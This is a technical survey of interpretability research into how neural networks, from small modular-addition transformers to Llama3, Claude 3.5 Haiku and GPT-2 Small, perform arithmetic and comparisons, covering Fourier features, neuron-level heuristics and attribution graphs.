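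The unification works because it leaves out how each neuron computes its activation. The Clock still multiplies, the Pizza still averages, and the Pizza still does poorly on nearly opposite inputs. These differences would matter to anyone who wanted to predict how a damaged network fails. McCracken and colleagues tested only modular addition themselves. They rely on Stander and colleagues' results for reorderings, and acknowledge that the many groups between these extremes remain unexplored. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), which also covers only modular addition, supports part of the claim in a different way. It derives the Pizza's discs as a flattened image of a torus (a doughnut shape), and argues that networks trained on the task tend to arrive at the same arrangement of logits.

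The template also resembles a bag of heuristics, except that a short formula generates all the blocks of candidates that the neurons favour.

### Other operations

Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, trained one-layer transformers with two separate sets of number tokens. Some learned only addition modulo 113, some only subtraction, and others learned addition together with subtraction, with finding the larger number, or with a duplicate of the addition task. In each of the five conditions, all 20 networks they analysed relied on Fourier features, and deleting the relevant directions cut every network's accuracy by at least 96 percentage points. Riemenschneider and Frank did not try to distinguish the Clock algorithm from the Pizza algorithm.

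According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026), Furuta and colleagues reported that networks trained to multiply use all frequencies, rather than the sparse set found for addition. But the ordering of the numbers can hide a sparse set. Modulo a prime, every number except 0 is a power of some fixed number, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. If we list the numbers by exponent instead of by size, multiplication becomes modular addition. Nguyen notes that Doshi and colleagues had already found these exponents in weights they derived by hand in 2024.

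This trick fails when the modulus is not prime. Modulo 15, both 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 equal 12, so multiplying by 3 cannot be undone. In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied a one-layer transformer trained to multiply modulo 165, which is 3 × 5 × 11. They sorted the 165 numbers into eight classes by the largest factor each shares with 165. Each class is a group under multiplication, with one member that plays the role of 1. Modulo 15, for example, 3, 6, 9 and 12 form a class, and multiplying any of them by 6 leaves it unchanged.

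Chen and colleagues propose that the network first works out which class the product belongs to, then scores the candidates in that class with a Fourier procedure specific to it. When they reordered each class's embedding by that class's exponents, a small share of the available frequencies accounted for over 94% of the variation in the five largest classes. The attention heads treated the classes differently, and the proposed scores explained a large part of the logits. The evidence is narrower than for addition, since the main analysis covers one modulus and one training run. If the account is right, a single description covers several mechanisms in the network, each of which handles only some of the products.

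### Tokenization and the optimizer

In all these tasks, each number was a single token and the sums wrapped round. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, trained transformers with about 300 million parameters from scratch on ordinary addition, where sums don't wrap round. The training data was 3 billion tokens of sums, and the Llama-3 tokenizer split numbers with more than three digits into chunks of up to three. One group of networks added numbers with up to nine digits, which could take several tokens. Another group added numbers with at most three digits, whose sum was also at most 999, so each number and each answer was one token. Fu and colleagues trained each group with two optimizers (the procedures that update the weights), Muon and AdamW, and used two random seeds for each.

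They then looked for Fourier features by checking whether the embeddings of the numbers contained strong waves at particular periods, and whether a linear probe could recover a number's remainder on division by 2, 5 or 10 from its embedding. Networks trained on nine-digit sums had strong waves under both optimizers, and the probes were almost perfect. In networks trained on three-digit sums, the probes stayed near chance, and the waves differed between optimizers and seeds. Muon produced waves at periods unrelated to 2, 5 and 10. With AdamW, one run grokked and the other never generalised.

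Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to the splitting of long numbers into three-digit tokens. To add 123,456 and 900,700, a network adds 456 and 700 to get 1,156, outputs 156 and carries 1. Every output token is thus a sum modulo 1,000, so a nine-digit adder has to solve modular addition. Three-digit sums never wrap round, so the training examples would look exactly the same if the rule were addition modulo 1,111, and nothing in them favours a representation with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Changing the number base had the effect this explanation predicts. In networks trained on six-digit sums in base 15, probes perfectly recovered the remainders on division by 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, where the problem can't be split into factors with no common divisor, the waves appeared at arbitrary periods and the probes failed.

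Two seeds per optimizer are too few to show how often each outcome occurs. The probes also cover only the embeddings, so they do not show which procedure the three-digit networks used to add. But the experiment is relevant to later studies of pretrained models, because Llama3-8B represents each number in a problem like 226 − 68 as a single token. Training only on sums of single-token numbers puts no particular pressure on a network to learn Fourier features.

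Fu and colleagues trained several architectures on 10 billion tokens of web text and found waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 in how all of them represented numbers. The waves also appeared in a count of how often each number occurs in the text. But a network can have these waves without being able to use them. Suppose a network placed each number on a line at the sum of its last digit and its number of tens. The arrangement would contain a wave of period 10, but 29, 38 and 47 would all sit at 11, so you could not tell their last digits from their position. A probe for the last digit succeeded on about 87% of numbers in a transformer trained with the Muon optimizer, but did no better than chance on an LSTM, an older type of network, even though the LSTM's waves were stronger.

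The text mattered too. When Fu and colleagues swapped the numbers between passages, breaking the link between numbers and the words around them, the transformer's score for the last digit fell from 85.4 to 28.8 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, but the waves hardly changed. Fu and colleagues list Nanda and colleagues' work among the studies that inferred modular structure from waves. Their criticism is weaker for that work than for the other studies, because Nanda and colleagues also deleted the Fourier directions and found that the network then failed.

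### A board game with many local rules

Othello is a two-player game on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. OthelloGPT is an eight-layer transformer that researchers trained only on sequences of legal moves, to predict which moves are legal next. Although the model is never given the board, a linear probe can read the state of each square from its activations almost perfectly, as long as the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of "black", "white" and "empty".

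A short algorithm can track an Othello board by starting from each new disc, looking along the eight directions, and flipping any trapped discs. The same steps work for every square. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim research report from 2024, found evidence that the network instead uses many independent decision rules, each confined to a small part of the board. The network's components also repeatedly strengthened and weakened its estimate of the board during a single pass. The researchers could not rule out that a compact algorithm runs alongside the rules, but their best guess was that the network uses only the rules.

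OthelloGPT is tiny compared with current language models, yet it seems to compute the state of the board with many separate heuristics, so small size does not guarantee a single algorithm. Large networks can also learn regular solutions. Fu and colleagues' 300-million-parameter transformers learned the same orderly number representations in every nine-digit run. But an orderly representation does not imply an orderly computation, since a probe can recover the board clearly from OthelloGPT despite its apparent mix of heuristics.

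OthelloGPT may have learned a patchwork of rules because of its architecture. A transformer has no loop that moves a rule around the board, so it may need separate neurons for each place where the rule applies. In modular addition, by contrast, one wave in the weights covers all the numbers. A commenter on the report doubted that repeating a general rule for each square would be more efficient than using a separate set of conditions for each one, and suggested that OthelloGPT might already be close to the best its architecture allows. Another suggestion in the same discussion was that OthelloGPT might resemble a network before grokking, with its rules in place of memorised answers, and could be studied from that angle.

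## Neuron-by-neuron tests of arithmetic in pretrained models

Pretrained language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, so their neurons also have other uses. Researchers can still test every input when the numbers are small, because two operands from 0 to 300 make only 90,601 pairs. Nikankin and colleagues used grids of such pairs to examine thousands of neurons one at a time in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, without further training on arithmetic. They concluded that the models combine many simple rules rather than running an algorithm or looking up memorised answers.

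### Locating the components

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, had already found the layers involved. They gave GPT-J and three other models pairs of arithmetic questions. While a model processed one question, they replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at one token with its output from the other question. In GPT-J, the replacements that stood out for their effect on the answer were in the first MLP layer at the operand tokens, and in attention layers 11 to 18 and the MLP layers around 19 and 20 at the last token.

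To separate the layers that carry the operands from those that carry the result, Stolfo and colleagues paired questions with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. The late MLP layers at the last token accounted for 40.2% of the total effect of all MLP layers when the answers differed, but 4.4% when they matched. The effect of the attention layers hardly changed. Attention therefore seems to bring the operands to the last token, where the MLP layers compute the result. On questions about facts, the same MLP layers accounted for 4.2%. They did not establish how the MLP layers turn operands into an answer, a question Nikankin and colleagues took up.

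Nikankin and colleagues used bare four-token prompts such as "226 - 68 =", with no worked examples. They took 100 prompts per operator to find the circuit and another 100 to test it, and kept only prompts that the model answered correctly. They replaced the output of one MLP layer or attention head with its value on a random other prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and scored the effect with the same formula as Stolfo and colleagues:

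E = ½ × [(P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r)]

Here r is the right answer, r′ is the answer to the other prompt, and P and P\* are the probabilities before and after the swap. Suppose a swap lowers the probability of r from 0.9 to 0.3 and raises the probability of r′ from 0.001 to 0.02. The two fractions are 19 and 2, so E is 10.5, and most of it comes from the increase for r′, which is less than two percentage points. Such a score could easily distort a ranking of components, but Nikankin and colleagues found the same leading components when they used logits.

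In Llama3-8B, the circuit consists of the MLP layers and a few attention heads. Three heads matter for all four operators. One in layer 16 copies the first operand to the equals sign, one in layer 15 copies the second operand, and one in layer 2 copies the operator. The circuit performed just as well when the researchers blocked information from moving into the tokens these heads read, before the heads read them, so each head carries information only about the token it reads. Six heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20.

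The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96, ranging from 0.90 for multiplication to 0.98 for subtraction. This figure is based on the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token. If the correct answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong one has the highest logit, 20, the score is 0.95 even though the model has answered wrongly. A faithfulness of 0.96 therefore does not mean that 96% of answers were correct. The circuit also kept every MLP layer whole at this stage, so the figure mostly shows that the model can do arithmetic without nearly all of its attention heads.

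### From layers to neurons

Linear probes could decode the answer accurately only at the equals sign, from about layer 16 of Llama3-8B's 32 layers onward. Nikankin and colleagues therefore patched individual MLP neurons at that position in the later layers and ranked them by effect. Faithfulness stayed high when they kept the top 200 neurons in each layer, about 1.5% of the layer, and mean-ablated the rest. This left 3,200 neurons per operator across 16 layers. The sets for any two operators shared 54% of their combined neurons on average, so the researchers analysed a separate circuit for each of the four operators.

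For each of these neurons they drew a grid, with one operand along each axis and the neuron's activation as the colour. A neuron that responds to a range of values of the first operand produces a band parallel to one axis. One that responds to a range of results produces a diagonal band, because pairs with the same sum or difference lie along a diagonal. One that responds to a particular remainder produces repeating stripes.

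They also used the logit lens to find which numbers each neuron's output vector promotes. Nikankin and colleagues call a neuron a direct heuristic if it depends on both operands and promotes the matching results. One such neuron in layer 31 fires for sums in the 250s, and the ten numbers it promotes most are 250 to 259. An indirect heuristic depends on one operand. A neuron in layer 16 that fires when an operand is small has 922, 169, 322 and 258 among its top numbers, which have no obvious connection. This is expected because one operand gives little information about the sum. These neurons probably write information for later layers to use.

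### Giving each neuron a label

Nikankin and colleagues inspected the grids by eye and defined five types of rule. The last column gives a rule of each type that applies to 226 − 68 = 158.

| Type | The neuron fires when | Example for 226 − 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Range | an operand or the result lies in an interval | result from 150 to 180 |
| Modulo | an operand or the result leaves a given remainder | first operand is even |
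| Pattern | an operand or the result has given digits | result has 5 in the tens place |
| Identical operands | the two operands are equal | none |
| Multi-result | the answer is one of two to four unrelated numbers (division only) | none |

A program then compared every neuron with every rule:

1. List all the prompts that satisfy the rule, and call their number k.
2. Rank all prompts by the neuron's activation. For direct heuristics, first multiply the activation by the logit that the neuron's output vector gives to the correct answer.
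3. Take the neuron's top k prompts and calculate the share that is also in the rule's list.
4. If the share is at least 0.6, give the neuron that label. A neuron can have several labels.

This gave at least one label to 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operator. The researchers could not recognise a pattern in the grids of the rest.

The 60% threshold is stricter for some rules than for others. About 45,000 subtractions with operands up to 300 have a result of zero or more, and about 4,200 of them have a result from 150 to 180. A neuron unrelated to this rule would therefore match about 9% of the list by chance, so 60% is strong evidence of a connection. But half of all subtractions have an even first operand, so a neuron unrelated to that rule would reach about 50%. There are also 83 remainder rules for the result alone, which gives each neuron many chances to match a rule. Nikankin and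 colleagues had no true labels to check against, so they chose 60% by estimating the false matches and misses by hand. It would be useful to compare the 91% with the share of unimportant neurons that pass the same test.

The labels are also approximate. The program tries only some intervals, so it would give the label "100 to 200" to a neuron that fires for second operands from 105 to 205. A neuron in layer 29 has the label "result divisible by 8", but the ten numbers it promotes most are all divisible by 16.

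### Following 226 − 68

The first MLP layer acts on each number separately, before any attention head in the circuit moves information between them. One of its neurons fires for numbers above 100, such as 226, and another fires for numbers that end in 8, such as 68. Nikankin and colleagues interpret this layer as adding such facts to each number's embedding. Only about 1% of its neurons are needed for high faithfulness. The three heads then copy the information about 226, the minus sign and 68 to the equals sign.

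From layer 16 on, the neurons respond to the combinations they detect. The first operand is even, so neurons with that label fire, but whether the result is even also depends on 68. In layer 24, neuron 12439 fires because the result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other rules on the list also apply, such as the one for results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 4. The neuron for results divisible by 8 should not fire, and neither should a neuron in layer 30 that fires for equal operands and promotes 0. Each active direct heuristic slightly raises the logit of 158, along with those of many other numbers, and 158 ends up with the highest logit because more of the heuristics raise it.

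The order matters less here than in column subtraction. Indirect heuristics have to come before the neurons that use their output, but direct heuristics can add their contributions in any order.

### Removing the labelled neurons

Nikankin and colleagues ran two ablation experiments to test whether the labels identify neurons that matter. In one, they set every neuron with a particular label to zero, then measured accuracy on 100 prompts to which the label's rule applied and 100 to which it did not. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on the prompts where the rule applied, and by less on the others.

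They give two reasons why accuracy did not collapse. Some neurons do not fire on many of the prompts their rule covers, and the remaining rules still support the correct answer. One reader objects in notes on the paper that the procedure selected these neurons for being highly active on these same prompts, so it is unsurprising that removing them hurts those prompts most. This is a fair criticism. The experiment confirms that the neurons contribute to the answer, but it is weak evidence that they do so by implementing the named rule.

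In the other experiment, Nikankin and colleagues used each prompt's operands and correct answer to identify which rules should apply, then removed the neurons that best matched those rules. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of randomly chosen neurons associated with rules that did not apply. This held in both small and large models, and the effect was stronger in Llama3-70B than in Pythia-6.9B or GPT-J.

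This is better evidence, because the labels predicted which neurons each prompt needs. But the neurons in the comparison group should mostly be quiet on the prompt, and setting a quiet neuron to zero changes little. We would expect a similar gap in a network that ran a single algorithm using neurons that each respond to only some inputs, such as the modular addition network. The experiment shows that the answer depends on many selectively active neurons, which is compatible with a bag of heuristics and with some algorithms. It does not show whether the labelled neurons are everything the model uses.

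### Why the models make mistakes

The four models differ greatly in how well they do arithmetic. The table gives their accuracy in percent on operands from 0 to 300:

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97 | 96 | 84 | 92 |
| Llama3-70B | 97 | 99 | 99 | 73 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30 | 4 | 27 | 75 |
| GPT-J | 23 | 9 | 46 | 64 |

Division keeps only the whole part of the result, and the answer is 0 for half the prompts, which flatters the two weaker models.

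Errors are informative because a correctly executed algorithm would not make them. Nikankin and colleagues considered whether the model fails on some prompts because it has too few rules for them or because its rules give the right answer too little support. They compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. The prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, which counts against the first explanation. However, these neurons added slightly less in total to the logit of the correct answer, because they fired too weakly or because their output vectors did not promote it enough.

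The difference and the sample are both small. An algorithm that the model executes imprecisely would also give the correct answer too little support on some prompts, so the errors are consistent with both accounts. Nikankin and colleagues also found the circuit using only prompts that the model answered correctly, to exclude components that contribute to mistakes. This hardly matters for addition in Llama3-8B, which is nearly always right. But Pythia-6.9B gets only 4% of subtraction prompts right, so its circuit describes only those cases, and different neurons may be responsible for its typical wrong answer.

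### The rules during training

In the networks that grokked modular addition, a compact algorithm took over from memorised answers during training. Nikankin and colleagues tested whether something similar happens in a pretrained model by examining published training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B. They looked at every 10,000th step from step 23,000, when the model first did well enough at arithmetic, to the end of training at step 143,000.

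The neurons with a given label in the final model acquired it gradually during training. Some neurons labelled at earlier checkpoints later lost their label, but those that kept it until the end already accounted for an average of 79% of what all labelled neurons contributed at each earlier checkpoint. In the prompt-by-prompt ablation, repeated at every checkpoint, removing 25 matching neurons per layer always brought accuracy close to zero on prompts that the model had answered correctly. Removing random heuristic neurons reduced accuracy much less.

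On their project page, Nikankin and colleagues write that this makes a separate, algorithmic mechanism "unlikely". They also suggest that better arithmetic may require changes to training or architecture, because adjusting a finished model's activations would not give it an algorithm it lacks. The evidence makes it improbable that Pythia-6.9B switched mechanisms after step 23,000, but it doesn't cover earlier steps. Pythia-6.9B also ended training with only 30% accuracy on addition and 4% on subtraction, so it may not have reached the stage where an algorithm would appear. Llama3-8B is more interesting because it gets almost all of these sums right, but the training history comes only from Pythia.

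### The same neurons for symbols, words and code

If the neurons respond to numerical facts, they should respond however a question is worded. Stolfo and colleagues found an early indication of this in GPT-J. They ranked the 4,096 entries of one MLP layer's output vector by their effect on the answer, once with numbers written as digits and once with them written as words. Half of the top 400 entries appeared in both rankings, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

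Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this more thoroughly in Llama-3-8B and two smaller Llama models. They wrote each problem as bare arithmetic, as a word problem and as Python code, always with a single-token answer. Accuracy depended heavily on the form. Of 2,520 multiplications, Llama-3-8B got 96.9% right as code, 75.4% as bare arithmetic and 65.3% as word problems.

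For each form, they selected the 2,000 most promising neurons per layer with attribution patching, which quickly estimates a neuron's effect from the model's gradients. They then ranked these neurons by actual patching. The overlap between the three forms was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and declined further down the ranking, so the less important neurons are more specific to one form.

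Naganna and colleagues then kept the neurons common to all three forms and mean-ablated all other MLP neurons from layer 16 on. For addition and subtraction, faithfulness came close to the full model's when they drew the common neurons from the top 100 to 500 per layer. Multiplication and division recovered more slowly. Removing only the common neurons quickly destroyed performance, but removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

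Naganna and colleagues also took problems that the model solved in one form but not in another, and copied the activations of the shared neurons at the last token from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, and 80% to 85% of the multiplications. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the model has one set of arithmetic neurons, and that it fails in some forms because these neurons have the wrong activations.

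The shared neurons are well established, but the transfer result shows only that the model does not use entirely different output neurons for word problems. These neurons are late in the model and write the answer into the residual stream, so copying their activations from a run with the correct answer comes close to copying the answer itself. The experiment therefore does not explain why the activations were wrong. An earlier layer may have encoded the problem incorrectly, or the operands may not have reached the last token, and Naganna and colleagues left attention and the earlier layers untouched.

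The labels vary more across forms than the neurons do. They applied Nikankin and colleagues' procedure to the shared neurons separately in each form and grouped the labels into families, such as "result range" or "operand modulo". On average, only 30.6% of the neurons had exactly the same set of families in all three forms, with 53.9% for addition and about 20% to 25% for the other operators. This is far above chance, which is about 5% for addition, and the sets overlapped considerably even when they differed. But a neuron that implemented one fixed rule should get the same label whether the question comes as code or as a word problem. Either many of these neurons respond a little differently in each form, or minor differences move them across the 0.6 cut-off for a label.

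### Whether the labels exclude an algorithm

Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the categories themselves and that the model may divide up the problem in a way that people don't recognise. A more basic problem is that a category label describes when a neuron fires but not how. A neuron that fires when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180 has to receive something like the difference between the operands. If the residual stream carried the size of each operand along some direction, the neuron's input weights could subtract one from the other. Thousands of neurons could share that subtraction, and it would then be part of the explanation. The classification procedure cannot detect a shared step like this because it treats each neuron separately.

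In the modular addition networks, neurons that individually look like heuristics turned out to be parts of one algorithm. Some researchers similarly interpret the neurons of Llama3-8B as waves.

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, propose another structure that could underlie the heuristics. They argue that models add the units, tens and hundreds with three separate groups of neurons, even when each number is a single token. A neuron for even results would then belong to the units group, and a neuron for results from 900 to 999 to the hundreds group. They found both kinds of neuron in the expected groups in Llama 3 8B, but they examined only a few neurons and call this part of their work preliminary.

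They identified the groups with the Fisher score. For the units group, this compares prompts that have the same digits in the units place, such as 157 + 431 and 237 + 361, where both add 7 and 1. A neuron scores highly if its activation is similar within such a set of prompts and different between sets. They then swapped the activations of one group between two prompts. If they transfer the units group from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578, the model should answer 573, with only the last digit changed. The table shows how often the answer changed from the original one to exactly the predicted one in addition, when the prompts involved no carrying:

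| Group swapped | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 51% | 24% | 44% |
| Tens | 33% | 15% | 54% |
| Hundreds | 68.5% | 33.5% | 51.5% |

Changing one digit while keeping the other two is unlikely to happen by accident, so the groups must be at least partly separate. But the swap often failed, especially in the largest model. These results also use the cut-off that worked best for each group, and the groups are large. On average, 60.3% of the MLP neurons in a layer of Llama 3 8B belonged to one of them, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed. Swapping the units group in the same model also raised the probability of an answer with both the new units digit and the new tens digit by 10.6 percentage points, so the separation isn't clean.

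Column addition also needs carrying, and Baeumel and colleagues tested whether the groups do it. They took the units group from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12, and inserted it into 347 + 231 = 578. If the group also passed on the carried 1, the answer should move towards 582. It moved mostly towards 572, which has the new units digit but no carry. The model must therefore work out the carry elsewhere or get the tens digit right by a different method. The groups amount to three separate digit sums, and an addition algorithm would also need something to link them.

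How a model splits numbers into tokens also affects which mechanism it needs. Nikankin and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to models that read and write one digit at a time, because such models could process numbers much as people do on paper. Baeumel and colleagues examined one such model, Gemma 2 9B, which has to produce only the first digit of the answer at the equals sign. There, neurons sensitive to the hundreds digit made up 70% to 90% of each layer from layer 28 on. The group sensitive to the tens digit was large only in layers 28 to 31, possibly to check for a carry, and no group was sensitive to the units digit.

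## Attribution graphs of addition and comparison

Nikankin and colleagues' labels describe when a neuron in Llama3-8B fires, but not which earlier parts of the model made it fire. An attribution graph maps those connections for a single prompt. Researchers at Anthropic published the method in two companion papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how it works, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small commercial model from October 2024. Both papers trace how the model adds 36 and 59.

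### How researchers make a graph

A graph of neurons would be hard to read because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLP layers with units they call features. Like a neuron, a feature has an activation and writes in fixed directions. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the estimated output of that MLP layer and every later one. For example, the transcoder's estimate of the third MLP layer's output is a sum over features from the first three layers.

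Training rewards the transcoder for matching the real MLP outputs and penalises it, roughly, for each active feature. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active at any one token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

Replacing the MLP layers with the features produces a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues found that, after excluding easy tokens, their best replacement for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original in 50% of test cases. Next-token agreement and reconstruction error are separate measures, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) shows that they can diverge.

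Since the replacement model is often wrong, Ameisen and colleagues correct it for each prompt they study:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record how much each attention head attends to each token. They then hold these attention patterns fixed, along with the scaling factors in the model's normalisation steps.
2. They replace the MLP layers with the features that are active on the prompt.
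3. They add error nodes, which contain the difference between the features' estimate and what the MLP layers really wrote.

The corrected model produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Fixing the attention patterns also makes the connections between features linear, so a feature's input is the sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error nodes. Each contribution is an edge in the graph, and its size is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a connection weight. For example, a feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a later feature contributes 2 to that feature's input.

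Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the ones that matter, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute size of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If M is the matrix of scaled edges, the influence of every node on every other is

M + M² + M³ + …

where M² covers paths of two steps, M³ covers paths of three, and so on. They then prune the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. The default settings remove about 90% of the nodes and lose about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so when a feature gets most of its input from one, nobody can trace where that input came from. Finally, the researchers group related features by hand into supernodes, a step that others have since tried to automate.

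The graph describes the replacement model and is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers change the features' contributions inside the original model and check whether the output changes as predicted. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced software for making these graphs for models with public weights.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

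Ameisen and colleagues gave the model the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and plotted each active feature's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, much as Nikankin and colleagues did for neurons. The graph has one path for the rough size of the sum and another for its last digit:

| Step | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Read a number | near 57 | ends in 9 |
| Combine the two numbers | near 36 plus near 60 | ends in 6 plus ends in 9 |
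| Describe the sum | near 92 | ends in 5 |

*Circuit Tracing* also describes a path of intermediate precision. The paths meet in features for sums that end in 95, and the model answers 95. The rough estimate of 92 doesn't have to be accurate, because the closest number ending in 5 is 95, which is 3 away, and the next closest is 85, which is 7 away.

The middle row contains what Ameisen and colleagues call lookup table features. They are necessary because a feature adds up its inputs before applying a threshold. A feature that received the two numbers separately and fired for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which sum to 4 and 6. Both pairs of sums use the same four numbers, so the feature's total input is the same for each pair. If its input is positive for both sums in the first pair, it must be positive for at least one in the second. No feature can therefore detect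 "the sum is 5" in one step. The same is true of a narrow range such as 90 to 94, so the rough path also needs an intermediate step.

The interventions mostly matched the graph. Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of groups of features, a stronger change than deleting them. Reversing the "ends in 6" features suppressed the rest of the last-digit path and left the estimate near 92 mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. Reversing the "ends in 9" features gave 91, although by the same logic it should have given 92, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits. Reversing the lookup feature spread the model's answers over a range of about 5. Reversing the size features on the inputs suppressed the rough path without disturbing the last-digit path.

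This is good evidence that the model handles size and last digit separately on this sum. The labels are less certain. An estimate near 92 with a last digit of 8 should give 88, which is closer to 92 than 98 is, so the other paths must supply more information about the tens digit than the label "near 92" suggests.

An estimate of the whole sum could also supply the carry that Baeumel and colleagues did not find in the units neurons of Llama 3 8B, because the sum already includes it. Claude and Llama may add numbers differently, though.

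### The lookup feature outside arithmetic

Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" active in texts that contain no explicit sum. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where a period began at minute 6 and earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted that this one would end at minute 45. It was also active in a table of costs that rise by a fixed amount, and in academic citations. For example, volume 1 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995.

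They tested the citation by replacing the lookup feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as the graph implied. Naganna and colleagues found that Llama uses many of the same neurons for bare sums, word problems and code, but a citation is a much less obvious place to find addition. The graph does not show how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition, or how it finds the founding year.

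The effect of the feature for 4 + 5 also depends on context, so the feature is not a rule with one fixed effect on the output. On the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", it promotes the answer 9, but together with features that detect an unfinished calculation, it also triggers later features that help produce 27.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had calculated 36 + 59, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for its answer in that conversation contained the same estimate and lookup features as before. Lindsey and colleagues propose that the model learned to describe addition from people's written explanations, and learned to add through a separate process. The graph is incomplete, so the model might also carry the 1, but its description leaves out the rough estimate.

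Addition was a favourable case for attribution graphs. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even in these the graphs capture a small fraction of what the model does. They present the examples as proof that certain mechanisms exist, without claiming to know how common those mechanisms are.

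### The greater-than task in GPT-2 Small

In 2025, the interpretability company Goodfire tested the method on a mechanism that other researchers had already studied. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 Small prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible continuation is a two-digit number above 32. Over 10,000 prompts, the model assigned valid years an average of 81.7 percentage points more total probability than invalid ones.

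To find the circuit, Hanna and colleagues used path patching, which replaces the signal along one route through the model and leaves the others unchanged. They took the replacement signal from the same sentence with a start year ending in 01. They found that attention heads in layers 5 to 9 carry the start year to the last token, where MLP layers 8 to 11 turn it into a preference for later years. When only the circuit received the real start year, the difference was 72.7 points, or 89.5% of the original. When everything except the circuit received it, the difference was −36.6, so the model favoured invalid years.

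Hanna and colleagues then examined the 3,072 neurons in MLP layer 10, most of which had almost no effect on the task. No single neuron can compute greater-than, because its activation only scales one fixed pattern of effects on the logits, and 1732 and 1770 need different patterns. But the summed contributions of the ten most important neurons gave a rough greater-than, which became sharper as more neurons were added. GPT-2 Small thus seems to compare years by adding up partial contributions from many neurons.

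The same circuit also handled price ranges. But when a sentence gave the year an event ended and required the year it began, the circuit produced later years instead of earlier ones. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and general mathematical ability.

An earlier study, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), had already applied transcoders to this circuit. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* used the cross-layer kind, with 49,152 features for each of the 12 layers, or 589,824 in total. About 79 were active per token, and the replacement model reached 59% token accuracy. Goodfire made a graph for one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and took the 16 features with the strongest edges to each of the ten highest logits. This gave 160 candidates, including duplicates. Goodfire then ran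 about 100 prompts with different start years to see which years each feature promoted, and described nine features that it had picked by hand as especially clear or interesting. The table shows six of them:

| Feature | Start years that activate it | Years it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | no clear dependence | above 12, and most strongly above 60 |
| 461858 | 6 to 14 | 10 to about 30 |
| 349410 | 11 only | around 11 |
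| 402486 | below 27 | low years |
| 399423 | odd years | even years |
| 475549 | some years ending in 1 | years ending in 2 |

Some of this matches the earlier work. The graph runs from the start year to the last token, and the most influential features are mostly late ones that promote larger numbers. In ordinary text, several of these features are active just before a number larger than the preceding ones. Feature 425104 also responded to a later date in Roman numerals. Goodfire found this without the laborious interventions that Hanna and colleagues needed.

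Other results do not match the earlier study. The features for even years and for years ending in 2 have no clear counterpart there. Feature 402486 favours low years, which works against the task, yet it ranked 14th of 137 features by influence. Feature 349410 looks like a memorised entry for a single year. The texts that activate a feature most strongly often did not match its effects on the task, and Goodfire could not explain why.

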